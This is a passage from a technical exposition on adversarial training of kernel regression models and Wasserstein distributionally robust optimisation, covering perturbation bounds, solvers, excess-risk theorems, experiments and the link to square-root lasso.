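For the Gaussian kernel this is $2-2e^{-\gamma\|\delta\|_2^2}$. Requiring it to be at most $\varepsilon^2$ and solving for $\|\delta\|_2$ gives the Gaussian row below. The last column uses $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\gamma=1$.

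| Kernel | $k(x,x')$ | Input perturbations covered | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $x\cdot x'$ | $\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon$ | 0.1 |
| Gaussian | $e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x'\rVert_2^2}$ | $\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\sqrt{\tfrac1\gamma\log\tfrac{2}{2-\varepsilon^2}}$ | 0.071 |
| Laplacian | $e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x'\rVert_1}$ | $\lVert\delta\rVert_1\le\tfrac1\gamma\log\tfrac{2}{2-\varepsilon^2}$ | 0.0050 |

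The Gaussian and Laplacian rows in the table above have $\varepsilon^2$ where the published ones have $\varepsilon$. The paper's appendix mistakenly sets the distance between two feature vectors equal to $2-2k(x,x')$, which is the squared distance by the paper's own definition. For the Gaussian example, the published formula gives 0.226 instead of 0.071. At an input distance of 0.226, the kernel is 0.95, so the features are $\sqrt{2-1.9}\approx0.32$ apart, more than three times the budget. For the Laplacian kernel, the published formula gives 0.051, which is ten times too large.

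Earlier work supports the smaller numbers. The corresponding lemma of Xu and colleagues includes the square root, and *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (2017) bounds the feature distance for a Gaussian kernel by $\max\{\sqrt{2\gamma},1\}$ times the input distance, which for this example gives a safe radius of $0.1/\sqrt2\approx0.071$. The error affects only the size of the input attacks that a given feature budget covers, not the inequality.

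An ℓ∞ attack can change all $d$ coordinates of an input at once, so the ℓ∞ budget that a Gaussian kernel covers is smaller than its ℓ2 budget by a factor of $\sqrt d$.

### How loose is the bound?

An attacker who perturbs kernel features can reach points that no real attacker can. Under a Gaussian kernel every feature vector has length 1, while $\phi(x)+h$ usually does not, so most perturbed feature vectors correspond to no input. Forghani and Sadoghi Yazdi (2013), in *Comment on "robustness and regularization of support vector machines"*, used this fact to challenge a separate theorem of Xu and colleagues, which relied on the feature vectors being dense in the feature space.

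The function $f(x)=e^{-\|x-x_0\|^2}$, which has norm 1, shows how much the bound can overstate the damage. With a budget of 0.1, the feature attacker can move the prediction by 0.1 in either direction at any input. The matching input attacker can move $x$ by 0.071. At the peak, this can lower the prediction from 1 to 0.995 but can't raise it. Where the slope is steepest, it can change the prediction by about 0.06. The bound therefore overstates the damage by a factor of 20 at the peak and less than 2 on the steepest slope, so training with it shrinks the function more than the real attack requires.

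### The solver

The solver extends the one for linear regression. It uses the same identity to separate each point's residual, $r_i=y_i-f(x_i)$, from the norm:

$$\big(|r_i|+\varepsilon\|f\|\big)^2=\min_{0<\eta_i<1}\left(\frac{r_i^2}{\eta_i}+\frac{\varepsilon^2\|f\|^2}{1-\eta_i}\right)$$

If the $\eta_i$ are fixed, what is left is a weighted version of kernel ridge regression, which minimises the mean squared error plus $\lambda\|f\|^2$. If $f$ is fixed, the best $\eta_i$ is $|r_i|/(|r_i|+\varepsilon\|f\|)$. (The paper prints the reciprocal, which would be above 1.) The solver alternates between the two:

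1. Start with every weight $w_i=1$ and $\lambda=\varepsilon$.
2. Solve the weighted kernel ridge regression. This means solving the linear system $(K+n\lambda W^{-1})\alpha=y$, where $K$ is the matrix of kernel values between training points and $W$ is the diagonal matrix of weights.
3. Compute the residuals and the norm of the new function, then set

$$w_i=\frac{|r_i|+\varepsilon\|f\|}{|r_i|},\qquad \lambda=\varepsilon^2+\frac{\varepsilon}{\|f\|}\cdot\frac1n\sum_i|r_i|$$

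4. Go back to step 2 until the function stops changing.

If $\varepsilon\|f\|=0.1$, a point with a residual of 1 gets weight 1.1 and a point with a residual of 0.01 gets weight 11. A point that the model fits exactly would get infinite weight, so the implementation adds a small constant, which also guarantees convergence. As in the linear case, the penalty adapts to the noise, because $\lambda$ grows with the average residual.

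The alternation usually converges within a few rounds, but each round takes on the order of $n^3$ operations for $n$ training points, because it factors an $n\times n$ matrix. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that matrix would have 2.5 billion entries. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest conjugate gradients, which would reduce the operations per round to the order of $n^2$, and low-rank approximations of $K$, but they tested neither. The method removes the search over perturbations, but dataset size becomes the main limit.

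### Several kernels at once

Sometimes no single kernel suits the data, for example when the inputs combine different kinds of measurement. The model can then be a sum $f_1+\dots+f_D$, with each part in the function space of its own kernel. The attacker perturbs the features of every kernel at once, by at most $\varepsilon$ in each, and the worst-case loss becomes

$$\Big(\big|y-\sum_j f_j(x)\big|+\varepsilon\sum_j\|f_j\|\Big)^2$$

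The norms add up without being squared, as absolute weights do in lasso, so training can set a whole kernel's contribution to zero. The solver needs only one more weight per kernel. The bound on input attacks still holds, but only for perturbations that stay within every kernel's budget. If one Gaussian kernel has $\gamma=1$ and another has $\gamma=100$, a feature budget of 0.1 covers input perturbations up to 0.0071, a tenth of what the $\gamma=1$ kernel alone would allow.

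### The excess-risk theorem

Suppose the targets follow $y_i=f^*(x_i)+\sigma e_i$, where $f^*$ belongs to the kernel's function space and the noise values $e_i$ have a mean square of 1. Let $R=\|f^*\|$. The theorem bounds the in-sample error, which the paper calls excess risk. The bound depends on how closely a function of norm 1 can follow the noise:

$$\rho=\max_{\|g\|\le1}\frac1n\sum_i e_i\,g(x_i)$$

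Up to constant factors, the in-sample error is at most

$$\Big(\frac{\sigma R}{\varepsilon}+R^2\Big)(\varepsilon+\rho)^2$$

The best budget $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\rho$. If $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $\rho$, the model can fit the noise and the term $\sigma R/\varepsilon$ is large, and if it is much larger, the penalty shrinks the function too much. For independent Gaussian noise and any kernel with $k(x,x)=1$, the average of $\rho$ is at most $1/\sqrt n$, regardless of the number of input features. A budget proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ therefore gives an error of order $\sigma R/\sqrt n$, plus a term $R^2/n$ that matters only when there is almost no noise.

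The proof starts by noting that the fitted function $\hat f$ has a training objective no higher than that of $f^*$. Expanding both objectives leaves one noise term that could make $\hat f$ look better than it is, and this term is at most proportional to $\sigma\rho\|\hat f-f^*\|$. The proof then has to show that the penalty keeps $\|\hat f\|$ within a constant multiple of $R$. That step seems to require $\varepsilon$ to exceed $\rho$ by some fixed factor, so the printed constants are less certain than the rate.

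For kernel ridge regression, the corresponding bound is of order $(R\lambda+\sigma\rho)^2/\lambda$. It gives the same rate, $\sigma R/\sqrt n$, if $\lambda$ is proportional to $\sigma\rho/R$, but that choice requires knowing the ratio of noise to signal. Without that ratio, one might set $\lambda$ proportional to $\rho$, and the bound becomes $(\sigma^2+R^2)/\sqrt n$. With $R=1$ and $\sigma=0.1$, this is about ten times larger than the tuned bound. With $\sigma=R$ it is only twice as large, so the new method's advantage matters mainly when signal and noise differ greatly in size. In practice people choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation, so the new method mainly avoids that tuning.

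For very small budgets, the paper also proves faster rates, such as $\sigma^2d/n$ for a linear kernel with $d$ features. But these rates require $\varepsilon$ to be below about $(\sigma/R)(d/n)$, a threshold that again depends on the noise level.

The theorem covers only squared loss and fixed inputs, and like the linear result it doesn't bound the error under attack. Ribeiro and colleagues expect the same rate for new inputs but leave the proof to future work. If $f^*$ lies outside the function space, the bound gains a term for how well a function in the space can approximate it. A budget $\varepsilon$ that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ covers only smaller attacks as the data grow. Resisting an attacker of fixed strength requires a fixed $\varepsilon$, and the bound then no longer goes to zero.

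*Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) bounds the error under attack for regression on functions in Sobolev spaces, which limit the size of a function's derivatives. However, a different estimator reaches the best possible rate there. It projects an ordinary kernel ridge fit onto a ball of sufficiently smooth functions.

### What the experiments found

On unattacked data, the default budget did about as well as tuned ridge regression, with $R^2$ scores within 0.02 of each other on all five regression datasets that Ribeiro and colleagues tested. They chose $\gamma$ by cross-validation for both methods. For ridge, they also chose $\lambda$ this way.

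Simulations with a non-smooth target were less favourable to the adversarial method. With a Matérn-5/2 kernel, which produces moderately smooth functions, its test error fell as $n^{-0.37}$, while that of cross-validated ridge fell as $n^{-0.63}$. Ten times as much data therefore cut the error by a factor of 2.3 for the adversarial method and 4.3 for ridge. For a smooth target, both errors fell as $n^{-1.08}$.

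The main robustness test used Abalone, a dataset of over 4,000 shellfish in which the task is to predict an animal's age from eight physical measurements. The table gives $R^2$ on test data.

| Training method | No attack | ℓ2, 0.01 | ℓ2, 0.1 | ℓ∞, 0.01 | ℓ∞, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features, default ε | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Features, ε = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
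| Features, ε = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Kernel ridge, cross-validated | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.52 | −0.16 |
| Inputs, ℓ2 attack | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.52 | −0.14 |
| Inputs, ℓ∞ attack | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.52 | −0.11 |

The methods perform about the same under small attacks. Under the larger ℓ2 attack, training with the default feature budget gives an $R^2$ of 0.39, against 0.27 for input-space training. The ℓ∞ attack of 0.1 is the hardest, since with eight inputs its ℓ2 length can reach 0.28. Only the feature-trained models stay above zero there, and the one with the largest budget does best, at 0.30. But its score on clean data drops from 0.57 to 0.38, and it does worse than the other feature-trained models under every other attack in the table. On a wine-quality dataset, the same budget lowered the clean score even more, to 0.16, compared with 0.40 for a budget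 of 0.01.

The upper bound explains more of this for some kernels than for others. For a Gaussian kernel with $\gamma=1$, a feature budget of 0.01 covers ℓ2 perturbations only up to 0.007, far below the test attack of 0.1. With $\gamma=0.001$, the smallest value in the paper's search for the clean-data benchmarks, the same budget covers perturbations up to 0.22.

### Is input-space training a fair opponent here?

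Input-space training does worse than feature-space training under the attack it trained on, which is odd because both methods choose from the same functions. If input-space training reached its exact minimum, no other function in the space could have a lower worst-case error on the training data at that budget. With thousands of examples and only eight measurements, the ranking on test data should be similar, although overfitting could change it.

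The input-space baseline appears weak. On all five datasets, input-space training gives almost the same results as plain ridge regression, attacked or not, so 300 passes over the data with Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser, added almost no robustness. The training budget is also unclear, since the paper's text gives 0.05 and its tables give 0.1. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the feature-space problem is easier to optimise. That would be a practical advantage, but it doesn't show that feature perturbations are a better target for training. A stronger input-space optimiser might well match the feature-space results.

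The improvement over ridge doesn't depend on the quality of an inner search. On a dataset of US crime rates, the model with the default feature budget scored 0.44 under the larger ℓ∞ attack and ridge scored 0.21, a difference well outside the spread of either result. On the two smallest datasets, with 60 and 442 examples, the spreads mostly overlap. But the ridge penalty was cross-validated for clean accuracy, and a larger penalty would also shrink $\|f\|$ and probably make ridge more robust. The experiments don't include a ridge model with its penalty tuned under attack.

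Ordinary kernel models can be fairly robust without adversarial training. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) trained kernel classifiers on image datasets without any attack and selected them only for clean accuracy. In some multi-class tests, the robust accuracy of these classifiers was up to 40 percentage points higher than that of normally trained neural networks. They also propose an approximate form of input-space adversarial training for kernel classifiers, which is convex for two classes, and report that it improves robustness further. A regression version of this training would be a stronger baseline for the feature-space method than the one used in the Abalone test.

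## What changes when the adversary may move the whole data distribution?

In ordinary adversarial training, and in its kernel version, every training point has its own budget ε. An attacker who leaves one point alone can't use its budget on another. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) instead sets one limit for the whole training set. The adversary can replace the training data with any distribution close enough to it, and training minimises the expected loss under the worst of these. One reason to use DRO is that if the true distribution is among those allowed, the worst-case loss also bounds the expected loss on new data. For linear regression, DRO produces a family of methods that includes adversarial training and a method related to lasso.

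### The distance between two distributions

The Wasserstein-1 distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that mass must move to turn one into the other. Suppose the training data put half the mass at 0 and half at 10, and the adversary wants half at 0 and half at 12. The plan that moves the mass least leaves the half at 0 in place and moves the half at 10 to 12. Half the mass moves by 2, so the distance is 1. Sending the mass at 0 to 12 and the mass at 10 to 0 would produce the same distribution, but would move the mass by 11 on average.

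The order $m$ determines how to average the distances. At order 1, the two halves move by 0 and 2, so the distance is 1. At order 2, it is the root mean square, $\sqrt{(0+4)/2}\approx1.41$. At order ∞, it is the longest move, 2. Had the adversary moved both halves by 1, the distance would be 1 at every order. A higher order therefore penalises a few long moves more heavily relative to many short ones. In general,

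$$W_m(Q,P)=\Big(\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\,\|z-z'\|^m\Big)^{1/m}$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all plans for turning $P$ into $Q$. A plan may split the mass at one point and send the parts to different places.

Let $\hat P$ be the empirical distribution, which puts mass $1/n$ on each training example. The DRO problem is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q:\ W_m(Q,\hat P)\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

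Distances between inputs use the attack norm. Changing a label has infinite cost unless stated otherwise, so the adversary moves only inputs.

### Duality: a price for moving mass

The inner maximum looks harder than before, because it ranges over all distributions near the data. Strong duality reduces it to one number and a separate search at each training point:

$$\max_{Q:\ W_m(Q,\hat P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[L]=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon^m+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{x'}\big[L(\theta,x',y_i)-\lambda\|x'-x_i\|^m\big]\Big\}$$

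The multiplier $\lambda$ replaces the limit on transport cost with a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit. How far the adversary moves one point then no longer restricts how far it can move the others, so the problem splits into $n$ parts. The term $\lambda\varepsilon^m$ adds back the penalty at the limit. An adversary who stays within the limit incurs no more than this penalty, so the right-hand side is at least as large as the left for every $\lambda \ge 0$.

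The two sides are equal for some $\lambda$ because the worst-case loss is a concave function of the allowed transport cost $\varepsilon^m$. It is concave because the adversary can mix two distributions, and the mixture's loss is the average of their losses, while its transport cost is at most the average of theirs. A concave curve lies below its tangents and touches each of them. The best $\lambda$ is the slope of the tangent at the adversary's budget, which is the extra loss per additional unit of allowed transport cost.

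This is essentially the proof in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022). Some earlier proofs required a bounded or piecewise concave loss. This one requires only a technical condition that allows the maximum and the average to be swapped, not continuity or convexity. The formula can fail when the budget is zero. If all the data are at 0, and the loss is 0 there and 1 everywhere else, the worst-case loss is 1 for any positive budget but 0 for a zero budget.

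For a neural network, finding each maximum over $x'$ still requires a search through input space. Duality replaces a hard limit with a penalty, which may make the search easier.

### Why order ∞ is adversarial training

At order ∞, ε limits how far any mass can move, so the adversary can't move one point further by moving another less. Its best plan is to move each training point to the worst input within ε, which makes the DRO risk equal to the empirical robust risk of ordinary adversarial training. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) shows that for any loss, the DRO risk is at least the empirical robust risk at budget ε and at most the empirical robust risk at any larger budget. The DRO risk therefore equals the empirical robust risk at budget ε when the loss is continuous.

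At finite orders, the adversary can move some points further by moving others less. The Wasserstein distance never decreases as $m$ rises, so for the same ε, a lower order allows every distribution that a higher one does, and usually more. The worst-case risk at any finite order is therefore an upper bound on the adversarial training loss with the same ε.

### A variable budget for linear regression

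Let the model be linear with squared loss, and write $r_i=y_i-w\cdot x_i$ for the residuals. Moving $x_i$ by a distance $t_i$ can raise the absolute residual by at most $t_i\|w\|_*$, as in adversarial linear regression. The search at each point is therefore over a single distance. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, proved that for every order from 2 to ∞ the worst-case risk is

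$$\max_{t_i\ge0}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|r_i|+t_i\|w\|_*\big)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n t_i^m\Big)^{1/m}\le\varepsilon$$

At order ∞, no $t_i$ may exceed ε, so every point gets the full budget. At finite orders, the formula describes adversarial training in which the attacker also decides how to divide the budget among the points.

The proof compares this expression with the dual. Let $c_i=t_i^m$ be the transport cost of point $i$. The squared term contains $c_i^{1/m}$ and $c_i^{2/m}$, which are both concave in $c_i$ if $m\ge2$, so the adversary gains nothing by splitting a point and moving its parts by different distances. Earlier work had shown that the formula gives a lower bound on the DRO risk, and this proof shows that the two are equal.

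Take two training points with residuals 0 and 2, $\|w\|_*=1$ and $\varepsilon=1$. Without an attack, the mean squared error is 2.

| Order $m$ | Budget for residual 0 | Budget for residual 2 | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1.41 | 5.83 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 1.24 | 5.35 |
| 6 | 0.84 | 1.09 | 5.12 |
| ∞ | 1 | 1 | 5.00 |

At order ∞, the risk is $(1^2+3^2)/2=5$. At order 2, the adversary leaves the first point in place and moves the second by $\sqrt2$, which gives $(2+\sqrt2)^2/2\approx5.83$. The adversary uses more of its budget on points with larger residuals because the squared residual grows faster there.

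The dual gives the same answer. At order 2, for a multiplier $\lambda$ above 1, the adversary does best by moving a point with residual $r$ a distance $|r|/(\lambda-1)$, which gives a penalised loss of $r^2\lambda/(\lambda-1)$. Averaging this loss over the two points and adding the budget term $\lambda$ gives $\lambda+2\lambda/(\lambda-1)$, which is smallest at $\lambda=1+\sqrt2$. The minimum is $3+2\sqrt2$, or about 5.83, and the second point moves by $2/\sqrt2=\sqrt2$.

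### Below order 2 the risk is infinite

If $m$ is below 2, the squared loss grows faster than the $m$-th power of the distance moved, so the adversary can raise the loss by splitting a point and moving a small fraction of its mass very far. At order 1 with $\varepsilon=1$ and $\|w\|_*=1$, it can move 1% of the mass by 100. The average distance is 1, within the budget, but the expected loss rises by about $0.01\times100^2=100$. Moving 0.01% of the mass by 10,000 keeps the same average distance and adds about 10,000. Moving ever smaller fractions correspondingly farther makes the loss grow without limit, unless the weights are all zero.

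When $m<2$, the dual is infinite for every finite multiplier $\lambda$, because $t^2\|w\|_*^2-\lambda t^m$ goes to infinity with $t$. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) shows more generally that the worst-case risk is infinite whenever the loss grows faster than the transport cost. At order 2, the squared loss and the transport cost grow at the same rate, and any $\lambda$ above $\|w\|_*^2$ keeps the adversary's moves finite.

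### Square-root lasso at order 2

At order 2, the maximum over budgets has a closed form. The root mean square of a sum is at most the sum of the root mean squares, so

$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i\big(|r_i|+t_i\|w\|_*\big)^2}\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i r_i^2}\;+\;\varepsilon\|w\|_*$$

The two sides are equal if the adversary makes each $t_i$ proportional to $|r_i|$. The worst-case risk is therefore the square of the right-hand side. Minimising it is the same as minimising the right-hand side itself, and for an ℓ∞ transport norm this is the square-root lasso, which adds an ℓ1 penalty to the root of the mean squared error. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, first proved this equivalence with DRO. (Their δ is the squared radius, so the penalty weight is $\sqrt\delta$ in their notation.)

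Ribeiro and colleagues had linked adversarial training and the square-root lasso in another way, by treating both as regression with a perturbed data matrix. In adversarial training, the size of the perturbation is limited for each row (one example). In the square-root lasso, it is limited for each column (one feature across all examples), so the perturbation can be concentrated on a few examples.

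Expanding the square at order ∞ gives the three terms already seen for adversarial linear regression. At order 2 only the middle term differs, with the root mean square residual in place of the mean absolute residual. For normally distributed residuals the mean absolute value is about 80% of the root mean square, so the two methods penalise the weights similarly. They differ more if a few residuals are much larger than the rest. In the example above, the root mean square is 1.41 and the mean absolute value is 1, which explains the whole difference between the risks of 5.83 and 5. At any order between 2 and ∞, the risk lies between the risks at those two orders.

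### Small and large budgets

The two extreme regimes of adversarial linear regression, exact interpolation and all-zero weights, also exist at every order from 2 to ∞. When there are more features than training points and the rows of $X$ are linearly independent, the minimum-norm interpolator is optimal up to a threshold. For every order above 2, this is the threshold already given for adversarial training, $1/(n\|\hat\alpha\|_\infty)$. At order 2 it is $1/(\sqrt n\,\|\hat\alpha\|_2)$, which is at least as large and usually larger. If several vectors qualify as $\hat\alpha$, the formulas use the one with the smallest norm. Stefansson and colleagues believe this result is new for the square-root lasso.

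The jump at order 2 comes from what happens when the model stops fitting one point exactly. When all residuals are zero, the adversary does best by spreading its budget evenly if $m$ is above 2, but at order 2 every way of dividing the budget does the same damage. A tiny residual at one point is then enough to make the adversary put its whole budget there. Leaving the exact fit therefore raises the worst-case loss more at order 2, so the model keeps interpolating at larger budgets.

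All-zero weights are optimal if and only if

$$\varepsilon\ \ge\ \frac{\|X^\top y\|}{n\,\big(\frac1n\sum_i|y_i|^{m^*}\big)^{1/m^*}},\qquad \frac1m+\frac1{m^*}=1$$

The average in the denominator is the root mean square of the targets at order 2 and their mean absolute value at order ∞. The square-root lasso solution therefore becomes zero at a smaller budget than the adversarial training solution does. It also interpolates up to a larger budget, so a narrower range of budgets gives a solution that is neither zero nor interpolating.

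### How fast the in-sample error falls

Suppose again that $y_i=w_0\cdot x_i+e_i$, and measure the size of the noise by

$$\nu_m=\Big(\frac1n\sum_i|e_i|^{m^*}\Big)^{1/m^*}$$

The general result of Stefansson and colleagues is that if $\varepsilon>2\|X^\top e\|/(n\nu_m)$, the in-sample error is at most

$$6\,\nu_m\,\varepsilon\|w_0\|_*+2\,\varepsilon^2\|w_0\|_*^2$$

The bound makes no assumption about how the features relate to one another. At order ∞, it has the same form as the earlier bound for adversarial training, with smaller constants.

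If the noise is Gaussian and $n$ is large enough, the same budget as in adversarial linear regression, proportional to $M\sqrt{(\log d)/n}$, satisfies the condition with high probability. The in-sample error then falls at the slow rate, which is $1/\sqrt n$ for a fixed number of features. The budget again does not depend on the noise level. This was already known for orders 2 and ∞, and now extends to the orders between them.

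These bounds give no reason to prefer one order over another. At the smallest budget the condition allows, $\nu_m$ cancels from the leading term, which becomes $12\|X^\top e\|\|w_0\|_*/n$ for every order. Upper bounds can't rule out real differences between orders, and Stefansson and colleagues leave open whether such differences exist for some problems.

The proof seems to have a gap for orders strictly between 2 and ∞. To show that the fitted weights can't grow too large, it replaces an inner product between the noise and the adversary's budgets with the largest value that product could have. The factor multiplying the product can be negative, in which case the replacement reverses the inequality. At orders 2 and ∞ the product equals its largest possible value, so the proof holds. In between, the product is close to that value if $\varepsilon\|w_0\|_*$ is small compared with the noise,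 so the rates should still hold, probably with different constants.

The fast rate, $1/n$, needs more assumptions. The transport norm must be ℓ∞, only a few of the true weights can be nonzero, and the features must satisfy a restricted eigenvalue condition, which means that no vector $v$ concentrated on a few coordinates makes $Xv$ nearly zero. Under these assumptions the error is of order $\varepsilon^2$ rather than ε, and the same budget as before gives $1/n$, up to a factor of $\log d$. The printed bound grows with the square of the number of nonzero weights. A sharper standard inequality between the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms would make it grow linearly, as is already known for adversarial training.

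### Simulations and solvers

Stefansson and colleagues tested both rates on synthetic data at orders 2, 3, 6 and ∞, with ten runs for each sample size. For the fast rate they used ten independent features, five with a true weight of 3 and five with a true weight of 0, and noise with standard deviation 0.5. The in-sample error fell as $1/n$ at every order. For the slow rate they used two features with true weights 2 and −1, correlated to violate the eigenvalue condition, and the error fell as $1/\sqrt n$. The order made little difference in either case, as expected with Gaussian noise. Noise with occasional very large values would have been a stricter test of the choice of order, because the adversary would then divide its budget much less evenly.

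Between orders 2 and ∞, training still contains an inner maximisation, but over budgets rather than input perturbations. It is concave, and a program can solve it by searching for a single number. One of the paper's two solvers alternates between finding the best budgets for the current weights and updating the weights by a weighted ridge regression. The other passes the whole problem to a general-purpose convex–concave package. In the fast-rate experiment, the two gave nearly identical results, and the alternating solver was quicker for larger samples, especially at orders 2 and ∞.

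### Other losses with an exact regularised form

At order 1, the adversary can still move a small amount of mass very far, but the risk stays finite if the slope of the loss is bounded. For a linear model and a convex loss with steepest slope $\Lambda$ in the score, the worst-case risk is usually the ordinary average loss plus a penalty, $\varepsilon\Lambda\|w\|_*$. The main condition for this formula is that inputs may move anywhere.

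Under the hinge loss, an adversary that may move the whole distribution can cause a larger expected loss than one that moves each point by at most $\varepsilon$, as in adversarial training. In the earlier worked example, with margin 1.5 and $\varepsilon\|w\|_*=0.9$, moving the whole point gave a loss of 0.40. The order-1 adversary can instead move a tenth of the mass ten times as far. That tenth has a margin of −7.5 and a loss of 8.5, so the expected loss is 0.85. Moving smaller fractions proportionally farther brings the expected loss arbitrarily close to 0.9, but never to 0.9 itself, which is the original loss of zero plus $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$. An ordinary norm penalty on a support vector machine therefore protects against distributions that include a few extremely distant inputs. If inputs have a limited range, as pixel values do, the penalty may overstate the worst case.

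Blanchet and colleagues proved the exact forms for the hinge and logistic losses. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* extended them to several other losses, including three used for regression. The Huber loss is quadratic for small residuals and linear beyond a threshold $c$. The insensitive loss is zero for residuals below a set size. The pinball loss, used to predict the $\tau$-quantile, has slopes $\tau$ and $1-\tau$ on its two sides.

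| Loss | Order | Exact worst-case risk | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 2 | $\big(\sqrt{\text{mean squared error}}+\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_*\big)^2$ | Blanchet and colleagues |
| Hinge, logistic | 1 | average loss $+\;\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_*$ | Blanchet and colleagues |
| Smooth hinge, insensitive | 1 | average loss $+\;\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_*$ | *Regularization via Mass Transportation* |
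| Huber | 1 | average loss $+\;c\,\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_*$ | *Regularization via Mass Transportation* |
| Pinball | 1 | average loss $+\max(\tau,1-\tau)\,\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_*$ | *Regularization via Mass Transportation* |

Ridge's squared penalty is missing from the table because the order-1 problem never produces it directly. But for classification with an ℓ2 norm, every ε has a matching ridge penalty that gives the same weights.

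All these forms assume that labels are exact. If flipping a label costs a finite amount $\kappa$, the worst-case risk for a classifier with margins $m_i$ and a loss $\ell$ of steepest slope 1 becomes

$$\min_{\lambda\ge\|w\|_*}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon+\frac1n\sum_i\max\big[\ell(m_i),\ \ell(-m_i)-\kappa\lambda\big]\Big\}$$

The second entry in the maximum is the loss after the adversary flips the label, minus the transport penalty for the flip. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* argues that a finite $\kappa$ is more realistic, since few datasets have perfect labels. In regression, *A Robust Learning Algorithm for Regression Models Using Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2017) lets the adversary move targets as easily as inputs under the absolute loss, and the regulariser becomes the dual norm of the extended vector $(-w,1)$. Under an ℓ∞ transport norm this only adds a constant to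 $\|w\|_1$, so the fitted weights don't change. Under ℓ2 the regulariser is $\varepsilon\sqrt{\|w\|_2^2+1}$, which is flatter near zero than $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$ and so shrinks small weights less.

Exact forms also exist at higher orders if the loss grows like the transport cost. *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) covers losses such as $\max(0,z-c)^m$, where $z$ is the score. For these losses, the $m$-th root of the worst-case risk is the $m$-th root of the average loss plus $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$. The square-root lasso argument applies with $m$ in place of 2, and the adversary again moves each point in proportion to the $m$-th root of its loss.

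For most other losses the equivalence is only approximate. *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning* (Gao and Chen, 2017) showed that, for a broad class of losses, DRO behaves like a penalty on the norm of the loss gradient as the budget shrinks. At order $m$, the penalty is ε times the order-$m^*$ average of the gradients' dual norms. For squared loss in linear regression, this penalty equals the middle term of the expanded risk at orders 2 and ∞, and the approximation leaves out $\varepsilon^2\|w\|_*^2$. Chu points out that such an estimate is not a true upper bound at any fixed budget. The average loss plus ε times the loss's Lipschitz constant is a valid upper bound at every order.

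## How are neural networks trained against a distributional adversary?

For a neural network, Wasserstein duality still splits the worst-case problem into a separate search at each training point, but no formula gives the result of that search. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, made the search easier by fixing the multiplier $\lambda$ in advance instead of the budget. At order 2, training then solves

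$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{x'}\Big[L(\theta,x',y_i)-\lambda\|x'-x_i\|_2^2\Big]$$

The adversary may move an image any distance, but it incurs a penalty of $\lambda$ times the squared distance. A higher $\lambda$ makes the adversary weaker. Because $\lambda$ limits the movement only indirectly, one can find out how far the adversary moved the data only by measuring it afterwards.

### When the search has one optimum

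Let $\beta$ be the smoothness constant of the loss, meaning the Lipschitz constant of its gradient with respect to the input. Along any straight line through input space, the loss can curve upwards at a rate of at most $\beta$. The penalty curves downwards at the rate $2\lambda$ everywhere. If $\lambda>\beta/2$, the downward curvature wins in every direction, so the penalised loss is concave and has a single peak. Gradient ascent with a small enough step size reaches that peak from any starting point, and the remaining distance shrinks by a constant factor per step. (Sinha and colleagues give the threshold as $\beta$ because their general result assumes a cost with half the curvature of the squared distance.)

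Take the loss $f(z)=z^2$ and one data point at 1. The gradient is $2z$, so $\beta=2$ and the threshold is $\lambda=1$. The penalised loss $z^2-\lambda(z-1)^2$ peaks at $z=\lambda/(\lambda-1)$, where its value is also $\lambda/(\lambda-1)$. With $\lambda=2$ the adversary moves the point to 2, where the loss is 4 and the penalty is 2, so the worst-case value is 2. With $\lambda=10$ it moves the point only to 1.11, and the worst-case value is 1.11, close to the unattacked loss of 1. At $\lambda=1$ the penalised loss reduces to $2z-1$, which has no maximum, so the worst-case value is infinite, as it is for every smaller $\lambda$.

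As in the duality formula, adding back $\lambda\varepsilon^2$ gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss for a budget $\varepsilon$. At $\lambda=2$ the adversary moved the point by 1, and for $\varepsilon=1$ the bound is $2+2=4$, which equals the loss at $z=2$. For $\varepsilon=0.5$ the bound is 2.5, while the true worst case is $1.5^2=2.25$. The bound holds only if the program finds the peak.

### Training with the penalty

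For each image, the program takes several gradient-ascent steps on the penalised loss, starting from the unaltered image, and then updates the weights using the altered image. When the penalised loss has a unique peak, the gradient of its maximum with respect to the weights is the gradient of the loss at that peak. Sinha and colleagues prove that for smooth losses the average squared gradient of the training objective falls as $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ updates, as in ordinary training. Stopping the ascent early adds an error that does not shrink with more updates and that grows as $\lambda$ approaches the threshold.

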